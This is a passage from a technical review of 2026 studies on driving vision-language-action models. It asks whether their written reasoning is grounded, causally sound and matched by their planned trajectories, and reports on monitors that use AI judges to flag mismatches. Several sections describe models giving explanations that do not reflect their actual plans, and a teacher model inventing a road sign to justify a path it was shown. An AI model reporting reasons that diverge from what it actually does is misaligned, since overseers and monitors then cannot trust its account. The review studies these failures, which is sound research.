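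| Category | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning error | The conclusion doesn't follow, or it conflicts with traffic rules or with cause and effect | "The light is red, so nobody can be in the left lane." |
| Limited logical inference | The decision rests on one detail and ignores the rest of the scene | "Half of my lane is open, so I can keep my speed." |
| Target priority misjudgment | The model ranks competing goals wrongly | "A worker is close to my path, but I should avoid delaying the traffic behind me." |

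The first category covers more than faulty logic, because a model that believes cars may turn left on red can reason validly from that belief and still break a traffic rule. Four other categories cover hallucinations, overlooked or misread details, misjudged positions, and relying too much on either the text or the image. The last two categories, poor generalization and unstable decisions near a threshold, describe behavior across many inputs, so a single piece of reasoning is probably not enough to diagnose them.

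Logical reasoning errors were the most common flaw in both Qwen models, ahead of overlooked details and hallucinations. Some reasoning was faulty even though the final answer was right.

The error described in most detail comes from another model, InternVL2.5 38B. On the question about special circumstances, it sorted the options into groups such as lighting and weather, then treated one choice from each group as required, even when none applied. Nothing in the image or the question supports that requirement. Tang and colleagues link such reasoning to a drop in the 38B model's score, an exception to the family's general improvement with size. However, this error concerns the rules of the test, and a planner on the road doesn't have a list of options to sort.

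To label errors on a larger scale, Tang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,500 hand-labeled pieces of reasoning. On 180 new ones, its labels matched the human labels exactly 65.4 percent of the time, compared with 48.1 percent for GPT-4.1. Its labels are too unreliable to give precise error rates. The model is also given the correct answer, which makes it easy to find fault with any reasoning that led to a wrong one. All of the reasoning comes from answers to exam questions, so finding out how often a driving model's reasoning is incoherent as it plans would require checking those traces by hand.

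### Objects that matter now, might matter soon, or don't matter

A trace can also attribute a decision to a real object that didn't affect it. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tests for this error with 7,285 questions. In its example, a car approaches a junction with a green light while a pedestrian waits by the crosswalk and another car is parked on the right shoulder.

The green light is active because it is why the car is proceeding. The pedestrian is dormant because they don't affect the car yet, but would if they stepped onto the crosswalk. The parked car is a distractor because it is visible but irrelevant to what the car is doing.

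The formal test for an active object is whether removing it would change the car's behavior:

S(G) ≠ S(G without X)

Here *G* is the scene, *X* is the object, and *S* is the car's speed, acceleration and change of heading. "Without *X*" means that the object was absent throughout the preceding two seconds. A dormant object fails this test but could pass it within half a second through one realistic movement of its own. All other objects are distractors.

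A pedestrian counts as a dormant object only if they show signs of intending to enter the car's path, and a parked car doesn't count just because its door might open. So a distractor isn't always safe to ignore, and many careful drivers leave room for a door. Two people who independently labeled 50 scenes agreed least on dormant objects, scoring 0.63 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.91 for distractors.

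The questions follow a hierarchy of causal reasoning developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, with a preliminary level for discovering causes:

- **Discovery:** Which object is affecting the car now?
- **Association:** What tends to go together with the car proceeding?
- **Intervention:** What would change if the light turned red?
- **Counterfactual:** The car did proceed. Would it still have done so if the light had been red?

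The last two sound alike, but a counterfactual has to account for what actually happened and why. Suppose a car is stopped at a red light behind a truck. If the truck has broken down, the car would still be stopped had the light been green. If the truck was only waiting for the light, both could have moved. A model that considers only the light gives the same answer in both cases.

Chembu and colleagues used an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, to draft a map of causes for each of 3,189 moments from nuScenes. Human reviewers checked every map and corrected 46 percent, most often by relabeling a supposed cause as a distractor. The final questions cover 815 of these moments. In a separate check of 365 questions, a person who had not seen the official answers disagreed with three. The labels therefore look sound, and the corrections suggest that a much larger model also mistakes visible objects for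 causes.

### What the scores do and don't reveal

The test covered thirteen models, ten of them built for driving. The table shows each model's percentage of correct answers and the average displacement error of its ordinary planned path over three seconds.

| Model | All questions | Active objects | Distractors | Path error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason2 (general) | 70.6 | 68.7 | 72.0 | 1.79 m |
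| ImpromptuVLA | 69.3 | 69.1 | 71.7 | 1.27 m |
| Qwen3-VL 8B (general) | 66.0 | 56.7 | 73.5 | 3.68 m |
| OpenREAD | 63.8 | 69.8 | 60.8 | 3.97 m |
| InternVL3.5 8B (general) | 62.9 | 64.7 | 64.3 | 7.71 m |
| ORION | 57.3 | 30.3 | 78.1 | 8.10 m |
| UniDrive-VLA | 54.9 | 65.9 | 47.5 | 0.68 m |
| RecogDrive | 54.3 | 69.9 | 45.9 | 1.19 m |
| SafeAuto | 49.4 | 56.6 | 47.6 | 5.43 m |
| WiseAD | 39.4 | 50.6 | 34.5 | 2.91 m |
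| Alpamayo 1.5 | 36.9 | 46.4 | 32.7 | 1.31 m |
| SimLingo | 34.0 | 44.7 | 26.2 | 4.65 m |
| OmniDrive | 24.1 | 30.9 | 20.9 | 5.39 m |

About 83 percent of the questions are yes/no and the rest have four options, so random guessing would score 0.833 × 50 + 0.167 × 25, or 45.8 percent. The best model scored 24.8 points above that, and four models scored below chance. Lack of knowledge alone can't explain a score far below chance, because random guesses in the right format would score higher.

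ORION scored zero on the multiple-choice questions, which Chembu and colleagues attribute to a formatting failure, since they counted every answer their software couldn't parse as wrong. It scored 68.7 percent on the yes/no questions, the fourth-best result. That score doesn't establish good reasoning, because ORION's written explanations averaged only 0.19 when two language models graded them from 0 to 2.

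A tendency to answer "yes" may be another explanation. Some questions ask whether removing a distractor would change what the car does, and by design the correct answer should be "no". WiseAD, Alpamayo 1.5 and SimLingo got only 24 to 38 percent of these right. The same three got 66 to 73 percent on questions about two independent causes, where learning of one makes the other less necessary as an explanation. Cosmos-Reason2 got only 29 percent on those.

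Chembu and colleagues suggest that the weaker models did well on the two-cause questions because they tend to say "no", but then they should also have done well on the removal questions. A tendency to say "yes" fits both results better. It could also explain much of why the driving models scored on average 6.8 points higher on active objects than on distractors, while the general models scored 6.5 points lower. Chembu and colleagues conclude that driving training teaches models to treat eye-catching objects as causes. They may be right, but repeating the questions with black images and reversed wording would help rule out an answering habit.

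The graders scored every model's explanations lowest on stating the conditions that the conclusion depends on. The average grade for this was 0.54, compared with 1.16 for agreeing with the answer, 0.98 for locating objects and 0.95 for explaining how a cause works. In the half-closed lane example, the missing condition would be "if no car is coming up on my left".

The two graders ranked the models almost identically, though they could share a bias. The grades also cover only what the models wrote, and the models may have taken more into account. Alpamayo was instructed to answer yes/no questions in two to four sentences, which leaves little room to state conditions.

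### Whether driving training damages causal reasoning

Chembu and colleagues could pair four of the driving models with general models that had a matching language model, and all four driving models did worse than their counterparts.

| Driving model | General model | Drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| OpenREAD | Qwen3-VL 8B | 2.3 points |
| RecogDrive | InternVL3.5 8B | 8.7 points |
| UniDrive-VLA | Qwen3-VL 8B | 11.2 points |
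| Alpamayo 1.5 | Cosmos-Reason2 | 33.7 points |

Chembu and colleagues attribute the differences to the rewards used in reinforcement learning. Alpamayo's reward combines scores for reasoning quality, path quality and the consistency between them. Chembu and colleagues suspect that the consistency reward ties the reasoning to ordinary driving and penalizes explanations that would be correct in unusual situations. OpenREAD's reward has a separate component for answering driving questions correctly, whatever path the model plans.

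This is an inference, since nobody retrained a model with a different reward, and the evidence is weaker than four pairs suggest. RecogDrive's reinforcement learning changed only its planner, so the reward can't have caused its drop in accuracy. Its language model was also InternVL3, an older version than the one compared. The main text attributes the gap between OpenREAD and UniDrive-VLA to reward design, but the appendix does not list UniDrive-VLA among the models trained with reinforcement learning. That leaves OpenREAD and Alpamayo, which also differ in their base models, data and planners.

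Alpamayo's large drop may partly reflect a loss of general question-answering ability. It also scored below chance on Yan and colleagues' sensor questions. Chembu and colleagues found that, on questions below the counterfactual level, the internal values in its last ten layers varied in only 1.4 to 3.7 independent directions. The range for Cosmos-Reason2 was 43 to 58. Alpamayo's last ten layers also hardly changed its prediction of the next word, so it might answer poorly even if its earlier layers contained the relevant causes. The two models also received different instructions, so their training wasn't the only difference between them.

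ImpromptuVLA's 69.3 percent suggests that training for driving doesn't have to do much harm, although Chembu and colleagues did not test its base model for comparison.

### When the answer changes and the path doesn't

Across the 13 models, accuracy on the causal questions was almost uncorrelated with path error (−0.1). UniDrive-VLA planned the most accurate paths but ranked seventh on the questions, while Cosmos-Reason2 ranked first on the questions but fifth on paths.

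Chembu and colleagues conclude that the two abilities are independent, but thirteen models are too few to show that. A correlation of −0.1 in a sample this small is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5. The sample also mixes models with dedicated planners and general models that have to write coordinates as text. And comparing models can't show whether one model's path depends on its own reasoning.

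A more direct test is to change the situation in words and have the model plan a new path. For example, the model reads that a person has stepped onto the crosswalk as the car turns left, answers whether it would need to brake or steer, and must then plan accordingly. ORION's path stayed essentially the same in 98.7 percent of these tests and RecogDrive's in 89.0 percent. Other models overreacted. WiseAD did best, changing its path suitably in 48.7 percent of cases, and no other model did so in more than about 20 percent.

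No recording shows what a driver would have done in these altered scenes, so the 1,000 reference trajectories are synthetic. Claude Opus 4.6 placed each trajectory's positions one at a time, while software checked for collisions, lane position and impossible movements. A final check removed 177 of 1,177 candidates. The remaining paths are plausible, but braking earlier than the reference counts as error, just as braking too late does.

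The camera images also still show an empty crosswalk. A planner that gives more weight to its camera images than to a sentence will keep to its path, which is usually the right choice on a real road. The test therefore shows that many models don't plan a path that fits a stated premise, but it doesn't show that they would fail to respond to a pedestrian visible in the images.

Some of the error comparisons are also misleading. The counterfactual paths cover at most two seconds and the ordinary ones three, so the counterfactual paths have less time to diverge. Chembu and colleagues interpret several models' lower errors on the counterfactual paths as a sign that the models fall back on short, generic paths, but the shorter duration could also explain the lower errors.

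In a final test, the researchers replaced the reasoning trace in a scene where the car accelerates straight through a green light. They inserted five traces in turn. Two described an approaching pedestrian and a light that had turned red, and the other three were instructions to accelerate, turn left and turn right. Neither Alpamayo 1.5 nor OpenREAD changed its path noticeably when the images and motion history were available. OpenREAD's paths began to separate when the researchers hid the images, and separated further when they also hid the motion history. Alpamayo 1.5's paths did not separate in either case.

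The words did not determine the path in this scene. Chembu and colleagues go further and call the reasoning decorative, but one open junction with a clear green light is too little evidence for that. The words might have more influence where the images are ambiguous, and larger trace-editing experiments can test this.

### Reasons written to fit a known path

Some faulty reasoning may come from the training data. Developers often have a large "teacher" model write the reasoning traces that a smaller model learns from, and they commonly show the teacher the path the human driver went on to take. *Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how seeing that path affects the traces.

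One study used 100 scenes with hard braking, stops or sharp turns. A teacher model, Qwen3.5-397B, wrote two reasoning traces for each scene from the same images and instructions, except that one prompt also included ten points from the recorded path. Two people then graded the traces without knowing which prompt had produced each one.

| | Path hidden | Path shown |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings that found a severe hallucination | 29.0% | 50.0% |
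| Preferred in paired comparisons | 60.5% | 24.0% |

The remaining comparisons were ties. In one example, the teacher had seen the path and invented a sign that required a turn.

At the half-closed lane, for example, the teacher is given a recorded path that bends left. If it fails to detect the barriers, it still has to explain the bend, so it might write "a sign requires all traffic to move left". The smaller model would then learn to produce this sentence from images that contain no such sign. The trace presents the sign as the reason for the maneuver, although the teacher started with the maneuver and produced the sign to explain it. A check that compares the trace with the path would miss the error because the two agree.

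The 50 percent figure applies to scenes chosen for their difficulty, so it isn't an estimate for whole training sets. When the recorded path is hidden, the teacher may give a good explanation for a maneuver that the driver didn't make. The graders didn't see the path either, so their scores don't show when this happens.

Huang and colleagues then tested a related effect in smaller models, which chose the driver's path from six options. Some saw the options from the start, while others had to commit to a decision in words before seeing them. The table shows how often they chose correctly. Random guessing would be correct 16.7 percent of the time.

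| Model | Options shown first | Decision made first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B, no extra training | 28.1 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, reinforcement learning | 61.1 | 76.4 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, imitating the teacher | 64.0 | 82.4 |
| Qwen3.5 4B, no extra training | 34.0 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5 4B, reinforcement learning | 72.3 | 79.0 |

Deciding before seeing the options helped every time, but better choices didn't always come with better reasoning. When reinforcement learning rewarded only the correct choice, Qwen3-VL scored 0.442 out of 1 for well-grounded, coherent reasoning if it decided first and 0.428 if it saw the options first. Adding a reward for meeting a checklist written for each scene raised the score to 0.658. Imitating the teacher gave 0.909 for deciding first and 0.620 for seeing the options first, but the teacher was also the grader. Huang and colleagues report that its grades agree well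 with people's, though the grades may still be biased toward reasoning that resembles the teacher's.

These results concern the timing of the six options, not the recorded path, which is the source of the worry about training data. Huang and colleagues did not compare models trained on traces written with and without the path visible. The annotation study shows that a teacher model invents more reasons when it is given the outcome, but it is only a plausible inference that a smaller model learns to do the same from those traces.

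## Hand-checked reasoning and trajectories from one open model

For *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) checked 150 outputs of Alpamayo 1.5 by hand, comparing each reasoning trace with the camera images and the planned path.

Yu and colleagues ran the model in AlpaSim, an NVIDIA simulator, on scenes reconstructed from real camera recordings. Each output pairs one reasoning trace with the 6.4-second trajectory that came with it. To build the collection, DriveAlignBench, they chose scenes to cover 40 categories, then favored outputs with maneuvers or causes that the collection still lacked, and picked at random only when new outputs stopped adding any. Unusual maneuvers are therefore probably much more common in it than on a normal drive, and the percentages describe only this collection and this one model.

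DriveAlignBench omits three maneuvers because they rarely or never appeared in Alpamayo's reasoning: moving partly out of the lane to pass an obstacle, pulling over, and breaking off a lane change. The half-closed lane from the earlier examples could well require the first of these.

### Three conditions for a reliable trace

Yu and colleagues checked whether the trace was reliable before checking whether the path matched it. They call a trace reliable only if it meets all three of these conditions.

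| Condition | Requirement | Example that passes | Example that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | The images support every claim used to justify the action | Stop because the light is red, when it is visibly red | Keep distance to the vehicle ahead, when the only nearby vehicle is in the next lane |
| Safe | The stated action creates no visible hazard and breaks no traffic rule | Stop for a pedestrian in the crosswalk | Nudge into the opposing lane to overtake while a car is approaching in it |
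| Logically coherent | The claims plausibly lead to the action | Change lanes because the vehicle ahead is slower and there is a gap | Yield to a merging vehicle by changing into the lane it occupies |

The safety condition applies to the action as described in words. The people labeling the traces could not see the trajectory at this stage, so a bad path could not affect how they judged the text.

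Grounding is a stricter requirement than the absence of scene hallucination, because a claim also fails if the images neither confirm nor contradict it. For example, the model may write that the vehicle ahead is slower when the frames can't establish that. Alpamayo can easily make this mistake because its images cover only 0.4 seconds, during which the gap to a car driving 2 metres per second slower shrinks by less than a metre.

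None of the three conditions specifically covers omissions. If the model wrote "slow and move left because barriers close the right half of the lane", the trace could pass all three without mentioning the worker standing there. It would fail only if the stated action endangered the worker.

Of the 150 traces, 100 were reliable. Of the other 50, 43 had a grounding failure, 7 prescribed an unsafe maneuver and 6 were incoherent. The counts add up to 56 because six traces failed two conditions. Overall, 29 percent of the 150 traces contained a claim that the images didn't support, while only 4 percent contained a bad inference.

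By contrast, logical errors were the most common flaw in the exam answers that Tang and colleagues examined. The two results don't conflict, because Tang and colleagues' category of logical errors was broader and the models they examined wrote longer reasoning. Alpamayo usually writes a single sentence with one cause and one action, which leaves little room for a faulty step, but the cause can still be wrong.

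### Lane keeping and lane changes

The reliability of the traces depended heavily on the maneuver. GPT-5.5 sorted the traces by maneuver, and people judged their reliability. A trace can appear in more than one row because it can combine a steering decision with a speed decision.

| Stated maneuver | Reliable traces | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the lane | 61 of 75 | 81% |
| Hold a set speed | 8 of 10 | 80% |
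| Follow the vehicle ahead | 40 of 52 | 77% |
| Search for a gap | 6 of 13 | 46% |
| Change lanes | 16 of 42 | 38% |
| Yield | 3 of 8 | 38% |
| Accelerate to overtake | 3 of 10 | 30% |

Lane changes made up 28 percent of the collection but 52 percent of the unreliable traces (26 of 50). The difference in reliability between lane keeping and lane changes is too large to be explained by chance. The figures for yielding and overtaking are much weaker evidence. Three of the eight yielding traces were reliable, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 14 to 69 percent.

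The model mostly has to detect a car to justify following it, but to justify a lane change it has to work out whether there is another lane, which way traffic in it runs, whether the gap is free and perhaps where the route goes next. It can get any of these wrong. Lanes or lane markings appeared among the stated causes in 82 traces, of which 44 were reliable. The other 38 made up most of the 50 unreliable traces. Traces that cited the route were reliable even less often (11 of 25).

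This matters for rare scenes because a road closure or an obstacle tends to call for these maneuvers. The evidence is only indirect, though, because Yu and colleagues break down reliability by maneuver and cause rather than by type of scene, and a lane change on an ordinary motorway isn't rare.

### From 150 outputs to 72 sound plans

In a second round, the labelers reviewed the trajectories using an overhead view of the path, its speeds and positions, and the video. They decided whether each trajectory matched the maneuver stated in the trace and, separately, whether driving it would create a hazard. A path was a mismatch if, for example, it only slowed down when the stated maneuver was a full stop, or stayed in its lane when the stated maneuver was a lane change. The table covers the 100 pairs with reliable traces.

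| | Safe trajectory | Unsafe trajectory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the trace | 72 | 2 | 74 |
| Doesn't match | 19 | 7 | 26 |
| Total | 91 | 9 | 100 |

Only 72 of the original 150 outputs, or 48 percent, combined a reliable trace with a trajectory that both matched it and was safe.

Among the mismatched pairs, 7 of 26 trajectories were unsafe (27 percent), compared with 2 of 74 matched ones (3 percent). If mismatches were unrelated to danger, a split this uneven would appear in only about one sample in a thousand. The size of the difference is much less certain because there were so few unsafe cases. The true rates could be anywhere from 14 to 46 percent for mismatched pairs and from 1 to 9 percent for matched ones. The labelers were supposed to judge safety independently of the trace, but they could see it, and an obvious contradiction may have made some paths look more dangerous.

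Of the 150 trajectories, 17 were unsafe. These included 8 of the 50 with unreliable reasoning traces (16 percent) and 9 of the 100 with reliable ones (9 percent), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

An unreliable trace can be dangerous when the trajectory follows it, as with the hallucinated green arrow. In one pair, Alpamayo wrote "Nudge left to overtake the lead vehicle" while a car was approaching in the opposing lane, so a trajectory that matched the trace would head toward that car.

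A check for mismatches is therefore useful only after the unreliable traces are filtered out. In this study people did the filtering by hand, which isn't practical in a moving car. The monitor scores that follow all apply only if the unreliable third has already been removed.

### A car that ends up on the right by moving left

Automatically checking whether the reasoning matches the trajectory is difficult because the reasoning usually describes movement relative to the lane, while the trajectory gives positions relative to the car's initial heading.

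In one pair, Alpamayo's reasoning was that the car should nudge left because a trash bin was sticking out into its lane. The lane bends to the right, and after 6.4 seconds the planned path ended 6.58 metres to the right of a straight line along the car's initial heading. Because of the bend, that endpoint alone doesn't show that the path contradicted the reasoning.

| Measured from | Start | After 6.4 s | Sideways movement |
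|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line along the initial heading | 0 m | 6.58 m right | 6.58 m right |
| Center of the lane | 0.96 m right | 0.54 m left | 1.50 m left |

Within its lane the car moved 1.5 metres to the left, just as the trace stated.

To measure this, the software takes the possible routes from a detailed map and selects the one that fits the trajectory best. For each route *j*, it adds up the squared sideways distances *e* between the trajectory's points *k* and the center of that route's lane, and it picks the route with the smallest total:

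route = the *j* that minimizes Σₖ e²ₖ,ⱼ

Suppose a road forks, and three points on the path are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2 metres from the center of the left branch and 0.2, 1.5 and 4 metres from the center of the right branch. The squared distances add up to 0.17 for the left branch and 18.29 for the right, so the software selects the left branch and measures the car's position from there.

Because the software picks the route that fits the trajectory, a car that takes the wrong branch will look well centered on that branch. The distances alone won't reveal the mistake, but the monitor also receives the change of heading along the path, which may reveal it.

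The method also needs the map. NVIDIA's model card for this version, *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026), lists no map among the inputs, so the monitor depends on information that the driving model does not receive. In the simulator, the map is always available and matches the scene. At a road closure, the map may show where the lane normally runs while cones and temporary markings direct traffic elsewhere.

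### Three ways to detect a mismatch

Yu and colleagues built three monitors, programs that compare a trace with its trajectory and raise an alarm if they don't match.

The rule-based monitor uses a dictionary of 200 phrases to turn the reasoning trace into a list of standard actions. It turns the trajectory into a second list by applying thresholds to speed, acceleration and curvature. It raises an alarm unless every action from the trace appears in the trajectory's list in the same order.

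In the raw-waypoint monitor, an AI model called the judge makes the comparison. It receives the trace and the car's position, speed and acceleration at 0.8-second intervals, then scores the match from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 triggers an alarm. The lane-aware monitor works the same way, but its judge also receives the measurements from the center of the lane.

To compare them, the study uses the F1 score, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of alarms that point to a real mismatch, and recall is the share of real mismatches that trigger an alarm. The best combination, the lane-aware monitor with Claude Opus 5.5 as judge, raised 25 alarms. Of these, 21 were right, out of 26 mismatches in total:

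precision = 21/25 = 0.84, recall = 21/26 = 0.81

F1 = 2 × 0.84 × 0.81 / (0.84 + 0.81) = 0.82

The last three columns of the next table concern safety and speed.

| Monitor and judge | F1 for mismatches | Unsafe plans flagged (of 9) | False alarms on safe plans (of 91) | Median time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 0.38 | 2 | 20 | 0.002 s |
| Raw waypoints, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.62 | 5 | 30 | 2.9 s |
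| Raw waypoints, Opus 5.5 | 0.61 | 5 | 28 | not measured |
| Lane-aware, Qwen3.5-4B | 0.71 | 7 | 32 | 30.5 s |
| Lane-aware, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.78 | 7 | 21 | 3.75 s |
| Lane-aware, Opus 5.5 | 0.82 | 7 | 18 | not measured |
| Lane-aware, Jev 1.14 | 0.65 | 7 | 38 | 0.10 s |

Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, did better with lane measurements than Opus 5.5 did without them. Most of the gain from lane measurements came from fewer false alarms. Opus 5.5's false alarms fell from 15 to 4, while its correct alarms rose only from 18 to 21. Across the four judges, the lane measurements removed false alarms on 21 different pairs, and in 16 of those the two ways of measuring sideways movement differed by at least a metre. Yu and colleagues also adapted the instructions and examples for the lane-aware version, so the measurements may not account for all of the improvement.

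Small gaps in the table mean little, since only three false alarms account for the difference between 0.82 and 0.78. An earlier version of the study reported a best score of 0.75, with GPT-5.5 as judge, so two best scores are in circulation.

Some of the remaining errors came from judges taking words too literally. Qwen3.5-4B rejected a "stop" because the car was still moving forward at 2 to 6 centimetres per second. Other errors came from missing information. The judges received only the car's own motion, not the gap to the vehicle ahead, which they needed to tell whether the car "keeps its distance". They sometimes mistook mild acceleration for closing the gap.

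### Harmless mismatches and unsafe matches

Even the best monitor's alarms were mostly false. It flagged 7 of the 9 unsafe plans, but it also flagged 18 of the 91 safe ones.

More accurate judges would hardly change this result. Of Opus 5.5's 18 false alarms, 14 were real but harmless mismatches, and only 4 were errors in comparing the reasoning trace with the planned path. A monitor that agreed perfectly with the human labels would have raised 19 false alarms. It would also have missed the other two unsafe plans, because both matched their traces.

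Two methods that ignore the text did worse. The better variant of SelfOracle, which raises an alarm when camera images look unlike normal ones, flagged 3 of the 9 unsafe plans and raised 16 false alarms. A check for other road users within two seconds' reach of the car flagged 4, with 33 false alarms. Both are simple baselines. More capable safety monitors need traffic-light states and physical road boundaries, which AlpaSim doesn't provide, so the comparison doesn't show that reading the trace beats a good conventional safety system.

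Nine unsafe plans are very few, so Yu and colleagues looked for more. They ran Alpamayo on 117 hazardous or unusual scenes, selected 19 pairs in which the trace seemed reliable but the trajectory was unsafe, and kept 15 after a second person reviewed them. Ten of the 15 trajectories didn't match their traces. The other five did, since a trajectory can follow its trace and still be unsafe, for example by braking for a vehicle ahead but too late.

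The monitors with AI judges flagged between 7 and 10 of these 15 plans. With Opus 5.5 as the judge, the lane-aware and raw-waypoint monitors each flagged 7, so lane measurements gave no advantage here, although they gave a clear one in the main collection. The researchers picked these cases because they were unsafe, so the set can't be used to estimate how often Alpamayo plans something unsafe in a hazardous scene. It also can't be used to measure the monitors' false-alarm rates, because it contains no safe plans.

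The labels were also less consistent in the harder scenes. In the main collection, one person labeled most of the pairs after a joint practice round, and a second person independently labeled only ten. They agreed on reliability in nine of the ten and on matching and safety in all ten. This is weak evidence of high agreement, because two people who agree on 80 percent of pairs would agree on all ten about one time in nine. In the hazardous scenes, the second person agreed on reliability in 13 of 19 cases. Agreement was 14 of 18 on matching and 17 of 18 on safety, leaving out cases marked as unsure.

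Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, had four people label 100 driving traces and found a similar pattern. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between pairs of labelers averaged 0.48 on whether a scene description fit the images and 0.60 on whether the path carried out the stated action. Another labeler could therefore have counted noticeably more or fewer than 50 unreliable traces, especially when judging claims about gaps and speeds that the images only partly show.

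### Checking a plan before it is out of date

Alpamayo's simulated car gets a new plan every tenth of a second. The lane-aware monitor with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash took 3.75 seconds to check one plan. In that time, a car at 50 km/h travels 52 metres and Alpamayo produces 37 newer plans. With Qwen3.5-4B running on a local graphics processor, the check took 30.5 seconds, so it finished long after the 6.4-second path had ended.

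Most of that time went into text that the judges generate before they answer. Jev 1.14, a commercial model that returns a probability for each possible score and generates no text, took only a tenth of a second. But it also raised the most false alarms of the lane-aware versions, 38 on 91 safe plans. Opus 5.5, the most accurate judge, ran as a batch job, so it has no comparable time. The measured times also exclude the time spent preparing the lane measurements.

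Counting an alarm only when two occur in a row can reduce false alarms. On the 92 pairs with enough history, this raised Qwen3.5-4B's precision from 0.58 to 0.88 but lowered its recall from 0.88 to 0.60. A manufacturer might accept the lower recall if every alarm triggers emergency braking, but not if an alarm only saves the plan for later review. Yu and colleagues tested the monitors on recorded outputs and never let an alarm affect the car, so it is not yet known whether the monitors would make driving safer.

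### An automated audit of Alpamayo-R1

Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026), in *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, had already audited the first Alpamayo model using software instead of human labelers. They ran the model three times on each of 100 real driving clips, changing only the random seed. A program searched the 300 reasoning traces for keywords and compared them with automatically labeled obstacles and the trajectories.

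| | Mayumu and colleagues, Alpamayo-R1 | Yu and colleagues, Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Keywords and fixed thresholds | Human judgment |
| Claims about signals and lanes | Not checked | Checked |
| Unsupported claims | 8.9% of traces name an absent object | 28.7% of traces fail on grounding |
| Omissions | Counted | Not counted |
| Path carries out the stated maneuver | 62.1% of stops, 69.0% of decelerations, 100% of lane keeping and nudges | 74% of reliable traces |

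Overall fidelity in the audit was 42.5 percent, the average of 35.3 percent for objects and 49.6 percent for actions. The object score is the number of objects in both the trace and the scene divided by the number in either, excluding objects too far away to count. This penalizes Alpamayo heavily for leaving out objects, even those that don't affect its decision. Suppose the car is following a truck, with a pedestrian on the sidewalk and another car in the next lane. If the model writes "keep distance to the truck ahead", it scores one out of three, or 33 percent. Under NVIDIA's labeling rules, however, a trace should include only the factors that influence the decision, so this one would be correct. Many of the traces could therefore be good even though the object score averages 35.3 percent.

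The count of 94 missed pedestrians is doubtful for the same reason. The program counted anyone within 30 metres ahead of or behind the car and 15 metres to either side, including people on the sidewalk and people behind the car, where Alpamayo has no rear camera. The 94 cases also include repeated runs of the same clips. Some of the omissions may be dangerous, but the count doesn't distinguish them from omissions of pedestrians who were irrelevant to the driving.

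The stopping figure has a similar problem. A stated stop counts as carried out only if the car is moving at less than 0.5 metres per second at the end of the path. A car that brakes comfortably from 50 km/h, at 2 metres per second squared, is still moving at 1.1 metres per second after 6.4 seconds, so the program would mark that sound stop as a failure. The perfect score for lane keeping and nudges may instead be too high, since the paper describes tests for stopping, slowing and turning but none for these.

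Mayumu and colleagues count 78 mismatches, which would be 26 percent if the base is all 300 outputs. The share in DriveAlignBench is the same, but the match means little because Mayumu and colleagues used different rules and didn't exclude unreliable traces from their audit. They also rate 53.3 percent of outputs as having low consistency, but they don't give a formula for the score or explain how this result fits with the 78 mismatches.

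The two hallucination rates don't show that the newer model invents more. The obstacle labels cover only cars, people, trailers and trams, so the audit could not detect false claims about lanes. Lanes were involved in most of the unreliable traces in DriveAlignBench. In *VLADriveBench*, which used another simulator unfamiliar to the model, Alpamayo 1.5's hallucination rate ranged from 0 to 22 percent depending on the scene and the distance. It was highest near a stopped car in the next lane, where the model tended to describe a real car as doing something it wasn't, such as overtaking.

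In the audit, changing only the random seed changed the explanation in 88 of the 100 clips. Some of these changes may be only rewording, but each hand-checked trace in DriveAlignBench is one of several the model might have written at that moment, so a reliable trace doesn't mean that Alpamayo reliably understands the scene.

The random variation also complicates the audit's last test. Mayumu and colleagues blurred the front camera images and covered a tenth of each one. The path changed in 97.7 percent of cases, and in 14.3 percent it changed while the explanation stayed the same. They call these latter cases silent failures, because a monitor that reads only the text would miss them. But the paper doesn't report how often the path changes by the same measure when the images are intact and only the seed differs, so it is unclear how many of the changes were caused by the blurring and covering.

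Traces with higher fidelity scores had a lower average path error, at 1.69 metres compared with 2.28 metres for the rest. Crowded scenes could explain this difference even if the reasoning and the path were not linked, because they contain more objects to leave out and are harder to drive through.

To examine that link, Foutter and colleagues had a person review 200 samples from two Alpamayo models, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after, and judge whether the explanations differed and whether each fit the scene. The later model's sideways positioning improved most reliably when its explanation was better than the earlier model's. But its paths often improved when its explanation was the same or worse, so a more accurate path is not good evidence of more accurate reasoning.

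## Comparing stated maneuvers with planned trajectories in rare scenes

Checking traces by hand is slow, and DriveAlignBench covers only one model. Wagner and colleagues used software to compare each model's stated maneuver with its planned path, which let them test ten models on KITScenes LongTail, a dataset of 1,000 rare scenes. Wagner, Taş and colleagues had introduced the scenes in March 2026 in *LongTail Driving Scenarios with Reasoning Traces*, where they made the same comparison for three small open models. The latest version of the study focuses on the mismatch and evaluates whether the stated maneuver or the planned path was better when the two disagreed.

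### A thousand scenes and what makes them rare

The researchers recorded for two years from late 2023, mostly around Karlsruhe, Heidelberg, Mannheim and the Black Forest, on routes with many construction zones and intersections. They kept 1,000 nine-second scenes, or two and a half hours in total, with 500 for training, 100 for validation and 400 for testing. A model receives the car's last four seconds of motion, camera images and an instruction such as "overtake truck driving on the right", and has to plan the next five seconds. Some instructions are impossible to follow, for example because of oncoming traffic.

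The scenes fall into seven types: heavy rain, snow, night, construction zones, overtaking and lane changes, intersections, and a "specifically selected" group with accidents, road closures and combinations of the other types. In one selected scene, climate activists sit on the road and the car passes them in the oncoming lane.

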